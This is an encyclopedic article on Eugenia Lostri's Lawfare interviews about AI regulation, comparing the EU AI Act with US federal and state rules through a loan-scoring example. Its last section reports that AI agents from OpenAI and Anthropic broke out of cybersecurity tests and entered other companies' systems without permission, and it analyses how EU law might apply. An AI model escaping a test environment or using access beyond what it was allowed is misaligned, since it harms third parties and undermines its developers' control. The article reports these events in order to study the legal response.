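# Eugenia Lostri's Lawfare podcast interviews on AI regulation and governance

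## Eugenia Lostri and the interviews she has hosted on AI policy

Eugenia Lostri is a lawyer and editor who has interviewed researchers, practising lawyers and other specialists about technology policy on the podcast of Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Cybersecurity is Lostri's main subject, but between October 2023 and May 2024 she also hosted three interviews that bear on AI regulation. One compared the American and European approaches, one covered the European Union's AI Act, and one covered American digital policy abroad.

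President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Such an order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act that December, and the member states gave the law their final approval in May 2024. Much of what Lostri's guests discussed in those months was therefore still a draft, or so new that nobody had to comply with it yet.

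### Career

Lostri holds a law degree from the Universidad Católica Argentina and a master's degree in law (LLM) from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, where she specialised in international law. According to Lawfare's undated biography, *Eugenia Lostri*, she worked for Argentina's Secretariat for Strategic Affairs and for the City of Buenos Aires's international and institutional relations office. She came to Lawfare from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where she had been an associate fellow.

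Lostri's first title at Lawfare was Fellow in Technology Policy and Law, which she held when she recorded the AI interviews. By January 2025, Lawfare was introducing her on air as a Senior Editor.

Lostri had probably left her post as a Senior Editor at Lawfare by July 2026, though she may still contribute. Lawfare named ten senior editors on its staff page that month, and she was not one of them. In October 2026 Lawfare still called her a Senior Editor in its list of contributors, but that list includes everyone who has written for the site, and some entries are out of date. One describes a contributor as a senior advisor at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the government closed in 2025.

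### What a host's questions can show

The programme that carried Lostri's interviews was called The Lawfare Podcast until late April 2024, and its episodes have been titled Lawfare Daily since then. Lawfare describes it as a daily production in which members of its team interview policymakers, scholars, journalists, analysts "and each other". The Play Podcasts directory page *The Lawfare Podcast* lists 2,950 episodes, including reruns and sister programmes, so Lostri's AI interviews are a very small part of the archive.

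In an ordinary episode, one member of the team interviews a guest, and the guest makes the claims. On a panel, the team members discuss the topics themselves, so what they say is fair evidence of what they think. On December 12, 2024, for example, Lostri joined her colleagues Scott R. Anderson, Benjamin Wittes and Tyler McBrien on Rational Security, Lawfare's weekly discussion programme. With no visiting expert to question, they discussed the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, the nomination of Kash Patel to run the FBI, and a court ruling on sanctions against the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash.

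A host's question is much weaker evidence of the host's own views than an article is. Someone who writes an article puts their name to a claim and usually gives reasons for it. A host who asks whether a law will burden small companies may believe it will, doubt it, or expect listeners to be wondering. Good interviewers also raise objections they don't share, because the guest's reply is often the most useful part of the conversation. The choice of guest and subject is slightly better evidence, since it shows what the host or the editors thought worth discussing for most of an hour, but it also depends heavily on the week's news.

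Episode descriptions need still more care. Lawfare publishes transcripts for only some of its podcasts, and a typical description is a paragraph or two listing topics that "they discussed", without identifying who raised them or what either person said. The description of the February 2024 episode, Lawfare's *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act*, also includes the remark that the challenge "now will be effective implementation", but this appears in unsigned introductory text, and nothing ties it to Lostri personally.

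The same problem affects her one known appearance in a programme where Lawfare staff took questions that touched on AI. In the "Ask Us Anything" episode of January 2, 2025, Lostri and nine colleagues answered listeners' questions on subjects from presidential pardons to the risks of AI. The episode description, as reproduced by Play Podcasts, does not match speakers to subjects, so any of the ten could have given the answer on AI risk.

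### The episodes on AI and digital policy

In the earliest of the three interviews, from October 2023, Lostri spoke with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri, who were special counsel and counsel, respectively, at the international law firm WilmerHale. According to the firm's notice, *Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri Featured on The Lawfare Podcast* (2023), they discussed how various governments had responded to the promises and risks of AI, and how the changing field affected the two lawyers' work for clients.

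Benizri, who works in the firm's Brussels office, returned alone for an episode dated February 16, 2024. By then the EU's governments had settled the technical text of the AI Act, after some had maintained reservations about the December political deal. The conversation covered the influence of domestic politics on the final text and preparation by governments and businesses for the new duties, according to WilmerHale's *Itsiq Benizri Discusses the EU AI Act on The Lawfare Podcast* (2024).

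Lawfare reran this interview on July 5, 2025, in its Lawfare Archive series, with the original introduction: "The EU has finally agreed to its AI Act." The Act had been in force for eleven months by then, but the lawyer in the interview was discussing a text that the European Parliament had not yet voted on.

Every guest on these two episodes came from the same firm, and Benizri covered European law both times, so the answers reflect a narrow range of perspectives. Lawyers who advise companies know in detail what a rule will require of a client, but they less often have to ask whether the rule is strict enough to protect the public. No regulator, consumer advocate or AI researcher was there to raise that question.

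The May 2024 interview covered American international digital policy, which includes AI among other subjects. Around the same time, Lostri recorded a companion piece with Pablo Chavez, an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The occasion was the State Department's new International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy, which is based on "digital solidarity", the department's term for cooperation among partner countries on technology. The department offered this as an alternative to each country seeking digital self-sufficiency. Policies of self-sufficiency are usually called digital sovereignty. A government may, for instance, require companies to store its citizens' data inside its borders, or steer public contracts to domestic cloud providers.

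Chavez was an obvious guest because he had promoted the idea of digital solidarity in a Lawfare article in 2022, two years before the strategy came out. According to Lawfare's summary, he and Lostri discussed the range of policies that can count as digital sovereignty, the alternative that solidarity offers, and how that term's meaning changed between his article and the government's document. The episode is useful background to the May interview, but it is not about AI regulation and adds nothing on the AI Act or American AI law.

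### Cybersecurity, and who covered AI

Most of Lostri's episodes concern cybersecurity. On January 8, 2025, she spoke with Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, the founder of the hacker conference DistrictCon, and Nina Alli, who runs the Biohacking Village. A "village" is a section of a hacker conference devoted to one kind of technology, such as medical devices or voting machines, where people can take equipment apart to look for flaws. Bernsen and Alli had written a report, *It Takes a Village*, that drew on the experience of seven villages and argued that policymakers could learn from them.

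Two weeks later, Lostri discussed the recent damage to undersea cables, which carry most internet traffic between continents. The conversation covered the investigations then under way, plans to protect the cables from accidents and sabotage, and jurisdiction, which is awkward when a ship from one country damages a cable owned by companies in others. She has also worked with Justin Sherman, a researcher on technology and security, on Lawfare's Security by Design project. It examines the idea that software makers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving customers to fix the flaws.

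Lostri has also hosted interviews outside AI policy when she had particular knowledge of the topic. In December 2023, for example, she interviewed the political consultant Ana Iparraguirre about Javier Milei, the new president of Argentina.

Her guest on the undersea cables was a colleague, Kevin Frazier, and it was Frazier who did much of Lawfare's interviewing on AI. He was the publication's Tarbell Fellow in Artificial Intelligence at the time. Between December 9, 2024 and January 24, 2025 he hosted at least five episodes on AI or closely related risks:

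| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2024 | Kevin Xu | AI competition between the US and China |
| December 16, 2024 | Sam Manning | Sharing AI's benefits between countries |
| December 30, 2024 | Daniel Holz | Existential risk and the Doomsday Clock |
| January 17, 2025 | Janet Egan and Lennart Heim | The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule |
| January 24, 2025 | Aram Gavoor | The Trump administration's first moves on AI |

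Lostri's known interviews from the same weeks are the two on hacker villages and cables. Lawfare divided its written work the same way. In *The Year That Was*, its review of 2024 (Wittes, Orpett and colleagues, 2024), Lostri wrote the chapter on cybersecurity and Frazier the one on AI. Her AI interviews therefore come from a fairly short period, before AI had so clearly become someone else's subject.

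### The two systems of rules her guests discussed

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a short list of practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. High-risk systems are those used where errors can seriously harm people, for example in credit scoring, hiring or border control. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. A bank or employer that uses such a system has lighter duties. For some other systems, the Act mainly requires openness. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally label it. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal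 risk and carry almost no new duties. General-purpose AI models are hard to classify by use because they can do many different tasks and be built into many products, so the Act gives them separate rules. Their makers must document the model, pass information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The rules for systems and the rules for models can both apply to one product. If a bank scores loan applicants with a tool built on a large language model, the tool is a high-risk system and the model underneath it is a general-purpose one.

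The United States had no counterpart to the AI Act when Lostri recorded her interviews, and its rules came from several places. A president can act quickly through executive orders, but a later president can revoke them. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, and Frazier's episode with Gavoor, which Play Podcasts lists, dealt with the consequences. Federal agencies can also apply laws that long predate modern AI. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a company that deceives customers about what its AI product does, because the law against deceptive business practices covers all products. Agencies can also write new rules where Congress has given them the power, as the Commerce Department did on January 13, 2025 with the diffusion rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models. Congress can pass a statute, which a president cannot revoke, but in 2023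 and 2024 it passed no general law on AI. That left room for the states. Colorado adopted a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, and other states considered bills. Congress can override such state laws, which is called preemption, so a company that complies with a state's rules today cannot be sure they will survive.

Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and Lawfare editor, led the known Lawfare episodes on this state legislation. They covered AI federalism, or how the federal government and the states should divide power over AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. None of Lostri's known episodes is about a state AI law.

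## The October 2023 interview on American and European approaches to AI regulation

On October 23, 2023, Lawfare released Lostri's 55-minute interview with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri about AI regulation in the United States and the European Union. Evers represents clients when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general investigates them. She had advised developers of large AI models and firms that wanted to use AI in their daily work. Benizri practices EU data and AI law.

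According to the introduction on the episode page, Lostri, Evers and colleagues' *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (2023), the risks of AI seem to range from "global doom brought about by a rogue AI" to bias in "systems that can determine whether you get a loan". Governments had begun to respond, but their ideas of suitable regulation were "already diverging across jurisdictions". The page lists Lostri, both guests and the podcast's editor, Jen Patja, as authors, so the wording may not be Lostri's. The guests had already made the point about divergence, in almost the same words, in a Lawfare article that July, which the episode description links to.

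The episode page has no transcript. It lists topics, including the breadth of regulatory options and the similarities and differences between jurisdictions, but not what the guests said about them. The July article discusses the same topics in detail. It is the best evidence of what Evers and Benizri thought at the time, but it is not a record of the conversation, and they wrote it with two WilmerHale colleagues, Shannon Togawa Mercer and Ali Jessani.

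### The guests' article

In *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation*, Benizri, Evers and colleagues (2023) start from a May 2023 open letter in which about 350 AI experts called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They take no position on whether the experts are right. They argue that governments and companies already agree AI needs regulation now, so the only open question is how to regulate it, and they compare three answers.

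The EU's answer was the AI Act, a single broad law that was still a proposal. Businesses disliked its breadth. The article criticizes the European Commission's first definition of AI for covering "virtually all algorithms and computational techniques". The proposed fines reached €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was larger.

Britain planned no new law for the time being and left AI to its existing regulators. According to the article, this would probably not be enough, since AI risks cross the sectors that separate regulators cover, and the regulators might lack the expertise.

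The American approach was "piecemeal". Four federal bodies, including the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had said that their existing powers against discrimination also covered automated systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress was holding hearings on whether AI needed a licensing requirement or a new agency. Some states gave consumers a right to opt out of purely automated decisions with serious effects, and Illinois and New York City had rules on AI in employment.

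The article also points out similarities. The state opt-outs resemble a right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the principles Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed for a federal AI law resemble the concerns behind the AI Act. A comparison from the same year by Just Security, a law and policy site, also found American support for the European model of transparency and risk management. The clearest difference it found was that American lawmakers were reluctant to declare any use of AI too dangerous to allow.

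The article emphasizes divergence but ends with a prediction of some convergence. American states had copied parts of the GDPR, and they might do the same with the AI Act. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so an American company might adopt it as its default standard worldwide. This spread of EU rules through foreign companies and governments is known as the Brussels effect.

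The article therefore advises companies to start managing AI risks now, because those that wait for settled law may find they have wasted time. It also advises them to watch the voluntary codes and interim standards, which were likely to shape the later rules, and to check whether their training data includes personal data, which privacy laws may already cover. Much of the article reads like a memo to clients, and WilmerHale reposted it on its own blog two days after Lawfare published it.

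### A loan decision under each set of rules

The loan example from the episode's introduction shows what the differences mean in practice. Suppose a bank buys a scoring model from a software company and uses it to refuse an applicant. The refusal could be wrong because her credit file contains someone else's missed payment, or because the model has learned a pattern that correlates with ethnicity and so scores people from her neighbourhood too low.

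The AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use. Before selling the model, the software company must carry out a conformity assessment, which Benizri and colleagues describe as a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality. The final Act lets the company do this check itself for credit scoring. Before first using the model, the bank must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The bank must also assign someone competent to oversee the model, tell the applicant that it uses such a system and, if she asks, explain the system's role in the refusal.

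The GDPR adds a right to contest decisions that a machine makes alone. Banks might once have avoided such challenges by having an employee sign off on every score. But in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

American federal law has no equivalent of the conformity assessment. The applicant's main protections are two statutes from the 1970s that apply whether or not the bank uses AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and she can sue under it. It also generally gives the bank 30 days to tell her its decision and entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her which agency supplied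 the report, and she can then dispute the false entry.

These rights work fairly well for the missed payment but less well for the skewed model, because one applicant sees only her own refusal and can't compare it with thousands of others. A regulator can make that comparison, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Such cases are the usual way to challenge a biased model when nobody intended the bias.

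The article names lending among the decisions covered by state opt-out rights, but Colorado's privacy act exempted banks that were already subject to federal financial privacy law. A newer Colorado law, SB 26-189, covers lending and takes effect on January 1, 2027. 葉 (2026) describes its requirements in the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The bank must notify the applicant before it uses the system. If it refuses her, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language, and to tell her how to request a "meaningful" review by a person. She can also have false data corrected. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, the bank must show her all the data that the AI used to deny the loan.

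The software company has to give the bank information on the model's intended uses, known limits and types of training data. Only the attorney general can enforce this law, so the applicant can't sue under it. Until 2030, a business has 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

Colorado's law is therefore closer to the old credit statutes than to the AI Act. It gives the applicant more information and a second look at her case, which should expose the missed payment. The AI Act is better suited to catching the skewed model, because someone has to examine the data before the bank refuses anybody. But every maker of a scoring model must do this work, even if its model was already fair.

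In a dispute like this one, Evers and Benizri would normally advise the bank or the software company, so nobody in the interview represented the applicant or the civil rights groups that bring discrimination cases. An advocate for borrowers would probably have asked early whether the applicant could sue. The article discusses private lawsuits only briefly, noting that an EU proposal on defective products would help victims prove their claims and that a pending California bill would give people a limited right to sue.

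People worried about the "global doom" end of the range were also missing. The article hardly mentions extinction risk after its opening, apart from a British idea for a global watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The wider podcast was less one-sided. Eighteen days earlier, in Jurecic, Perault and colleagues' *Talking AI with Data and Society's Janet Haven* (2023), two other Lawfare hosts interviewed the head of a nonprofit that studies technology's effects on society.

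### Biden's executive order and the November panel

On November 2, 2023, ten days after the interview came out, Lostri was a guest on Rational Security with Alan Rozenshtein, Quinta Jurecic and Scott R. Anderson. One of their three topics was the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that Monday. The description of the episode, *The "Regulatory Cage Match" Edition* (Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues, 2023), frames the topic as whether the order was a responsible step or would put American AI development "in a regulatory cage". The description doesn't give Lostri's view of the order, and the episode page has no transcript.

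The order constrained AI only loosely. Its firmest requirement was that developers tell the government about their largest models and share the results of safety tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the rest was instructions to federal agencies. On lending, the order only encouraged two financial regulators to have lenders check their models for bias.

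Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). This changed little for loan applicants, because the credit statutes stayed in force, but it removed the main federal reporting duty for developers of the largest models. Benizri and colleagues had warned in 2023 that nobody knew what American AI regulation would look like in one year, "let alone five".

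### American policy since 2025

With Biden's order gone, the states had the most significant American rules on AI, and the administration opposed those too. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order meant to limit state regulation of AI. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. But only an act of Congress, or an agency rule made under powers Congress has granted, can preempt state law; an executive order can't. Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor whom Hendrix (2025) interviewed for *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, had already predicted in an article title that the order would be "DOA in Court". The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State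 AI Laws* (2026).

Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the preemption covers laws on AI development. A bank's duties to a loan applicant would probably survive because they concern the use of AI, but the software company might argue that its own duties would be preempted.

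Colorado changed its AI law without waiting for Congress. Its 2024 act was the American law most similar to the EU's AI Act. It covered high-risk systems and required developers and users to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it in April 2026. The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement is SB 26-189, the law in the loan example. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a refinement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, calls the new law narrower than the old one, which never took effect.

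Even the new law's start date is somewhat uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's suit. The attorney general's draft rules nevertheless kept the January date, and the office promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

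Colorado's experience supports only half of the article's prediction about the Brussels effect. The state passed a law much like Europe's but withdrew it before anyone had to comply. Companies that had followed the advice to prepare early spent money on duties that never applied, though some of that work, such as identifying where they use AI in decisions, should still be useful under the new law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes that the EU also withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, which the article had discussed.

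In 2026, American policy moved towards control of the most capable models. An executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*. The order was explicitly voluntary and, as Just Security pointed out, created no licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the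 troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* criticizes the country's continuing lack of a clear, public process for such restrictions.

Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default".

In the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions…*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the same argument in August. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic case, in which the government stopped access to models already on the market. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's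 blog questions the legal basis for that action, raising the possibility that the export rules are "a strained fit". Rozenshtein, who had discussed the "regulatory cage" with Lostri in 2023, criticised the action as a "standardless export letter".

The contrast that Evers and Benizri drew in 2023, between one broad European law and scattered American rules, still describes the loan decision well. It fits the largest models less well, because the American government has intervened more abruptly than Evers and Benizri anticipated. In 2023 licensing was still being discussed in congressional hearings, and three years later the administration had something close to it without a new statute. The AI Act's thresholds and duties are public, but as of October 2026 the American framework for these models was not, so a company that wanted to take the guests' advice and prepare early could not look up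 the requirements.

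## The February 2024 interview on the EU AI Act

Lostri interviewed Itsiq Benizri for the second time on February 16, 2024, two weeks after ambassadors from the EU's 27 member states approved the final text of the AI Act. According to Lawfare's description, they discussed the Act's domestic politics, how to prepare for it, and whether it would "set the international roadmap for AI regulation".

The only public transcript is machine-generated, partial and garbled. It begins with a remark, evidently Benizri's, that the Act is not less prepared for future AI but isn't tailored to it either, and that law has limits when a technology changes fast. His answers on the three subjects in the description are not available in writing. Later events have largely settled all three subjects.

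### Domestic politics and the final text

The hardest bargaining was over general-purpose models. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no rules for such models. The member states and the European Parliament both wanted to add some, in different forms. In late November 2023 Spain, which then chaired the governments' side of the negotiations, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It identified models with systemic risk by two measures: more than 10²⁶ training operations, and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Makers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

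France, Germany and Italy wanted nothing stricter than codes of conduct for these models. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news site Euractiv that they hoped to protect European start-ups, such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, that might challenge the American companies. Both firms had lobbied their governments, according to the Reuters reporter Foo. Parliament was united against the idea. Its members thought it unacceptable to leave out the most powerful AI while smaller companies carried the whole burden.

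The political agreement of December 8 settled on the Act's two levels of duties for these models and cut the training threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. This final change made the law stricter on one of the points France cared about most, and France thought the new threshold was too low.

Officials then spent more than a month turning the deal into legal text, while governments tried to renegotiate it. Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* described questions about open-source models, exemptions and starting dates. Some states also wanted a narrower mandate for the AI Office, the new Commission unit that would supervise general-purpose models. But the December deal had fixed the operative articles, so governments could change only the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Belgium, which took over the chair in January,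 presented the final version on January 24 and told governments they could accept or reject it but not change it.

France looked for allies to delay the vote or defeat the text. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population must oppose an EU law of this kind to block it. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state.

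On January 30 Germany dropped its opposition. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, had become isolated within the governing coalition. France and Italy no longer had enough votes to block the text, even if Austria and Slovakia, which also had complaints, had joined them. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it chose not to oppose the text. The French government was divided. The culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders, and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police. On February 2 the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) records statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission.

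Most of what the reluctant governments obtained is in the European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). The Commission promised a template for the public summary of a model's training data, to balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders. It also promised to keep in mind, when updating the criteria for general-purpose models, that their performance was "evolving very rapidly". The French economy ministry presented this as a success, saying in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* that its position had changed "because we have been heard". But Open Future wrote in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France had "backed down" on both copyright transparency and the threshold.

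Open Future, a think tank on digital policy, is closer to the truth. The Spanish draft had already provided for a template and let the Commission update the threshold. France mainly gained a promise about how the Commission would use those powers. France evidently valued the promise, because it listed the Commission's commitments again in its own statement when the governments adopted the Act that May.

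Germany also got less than it asked for. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, Wissing's spokesman said the government wanted the Commission to clarify that the Act did not cover AI in medical devices. The Commission promised only a group of national experts to advise on how the Act fits with existing product rules and how to avoid duplicate procedures.

Austria thought the law was too weak. In a statement reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it called the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public "too far-reaching". It wanted outright bans on identifying people from recorded footage and on emotion recognition, rather than the Act's duties for high-risk systems. It also complained that the Commission could not add virtual assistants to the high-risk list if they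 later proved dangerous, because they fall outside the list's eight areas. These objections did not change the text, and the Commission only pointed out that the Act lets member states pass stricter national laws on biometric identification and emotion recognition.

The Slovak Republic (2024) made a smaller request, for a clearer definition of an AI system, and recorded its view that governments may still regulate how people use AI in private life.

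National politics therefore had most of its effect before December 8, as the big states' resistance up to that point helped keep the duties on ordinary general-purpose models light. The weeks of manoeuvring mentioned in Lawfare's introduction drew press coverage but changed the law very little.

### Preparing for the new duties

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) contains the original timetable. In 2026 the EU changed part of that timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and two related regulations. The Council of the EU's press release on the final approval, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the new dates.

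| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on indiscriminate face scraping | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those makers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
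| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of real people | None | December 2026 |

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), just six days before the first high-risk duties were due. The Act's checks on the scoring model therefore do not yet protect the loan applicant in the previous section. Until December 2027, she has to rely on the GDPR and older consumer and discrimination law.

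The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking that systems comply. Together these had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

The standards matter because the Act describes many high-risk duties in general terms. For example, it requires suitable training data but does not specify which tests the maker of a scoring model must run or what error rate is acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty under the Act. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, calls the result a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards as the softer part within. Without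 the standards, a company could not be sure how to prove that it had met its duties.

In their 2023 article, Benizri, Evers and their colleagues advised companies not to wait for settled law. For high-risk systems, that advice has had mixed results. A company that was ready by August 2026 was 16 months early, and it may have to redo some of the work when the standards arrive. It may also have fewer duties than it prepared for, because the Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give equivalent protection. The Omnibus also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery. Through these changes, Germany obtained in 2026 part of what it had failed to get in 2024.

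Even a duty that already applied became lighter. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Makers of general-purpose models got no delay. Their duties began on the original date, a month after Lawfare reran the interview.

Governments prepared worse than many companies did. Some were late setting up the national authorities they were responsible for, although they had known the deadlines since 2024. Companies could reasonably complain about being told to hurry by states that had missed their own deadlines.

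There is little good evidence on how ready smaller companies were. In December 2025, Kevin Frazier spoke with Graham Dufault, general counsel of ACT | The App Association, on Scaling Laws, another Lawfare podcast. *Graham Dufault on Small Businesses and Navigating EU AI laws* (Frazier and Dufault, 2025) covers a survey that asked more than 1,000 small and medium-sized firms about their views on regulation and their use of AI. The episode's description gives no results.

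Dufault's trade association, which represents app developers, ran the survey itself and was presenting the results just after the Commission had proposed the delay. It has an interest in showing that rules are costly. A thousand responses is a respectable number, but how the association recruited firms and worded its questions would matter more. Views on regulation are also a poor measure of preparation, since a firm can dislike the Act and still be ready for it. A better test would be whether firms had listed their AI systems and worked out which were high-risk.

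### Enforcement and the research exemption

The AI Office gained its main powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* summarises a Lawfare article in which Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, identified three significant powers. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a model's maker, evaluate the model, and order the maker to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

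OpenAI and Anthropic soon gave it a reason to consider using them. Over the summer both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The victims were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), citing American media, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

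It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers were already contesting its reach in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. An early version of this exemption appeared in the Spanish draft of November 2023, which left research and prototyping before release out of its definition of a general-purpose model.

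The companies could argue that the exemption was written for internal tests. If a model is still in development, its maker has not placed it on the EU market, and the AI Office has nothing to supervise. Ordinary computer-crime and liability law would then apply to the damage the agents did outside the test.

The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but this is a weaker reason than it seems for denying it to an agent inside another company's servers. Although the agent is clearly outside the laboratory, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape.

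A better reply is that the Act requires companies that already sell models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the development of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The negotiators added the word "development", which was missing from this duty in the Spanish draft, and so extended the duty to an earlier stage of a model's life. That should help the Commission if the escaped agents ran on a model that was already for sale, or on a closely related one. If they ran on an entirely new model, the case for the exemption looks much stronger.

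Timing is also a problem. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties on general-purpose models already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after August 2, such as inadequate safeguards that a company left in place.

Benizri's opening remark holds up well against all this. The Act had some means of dealing with newer AI through its rules for general-purpose models, a threshold the Commission could update, and an office with the power to ask questions. As Kaminski points out, though, the Act is built on Europe's product safety system, and the provisions on general-purpose models were a later addition that departs from it. Product safety law mostly assumes that the danger begins when a product reaches the customer, but an AI agent can do harm during a test, before there is any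 product.

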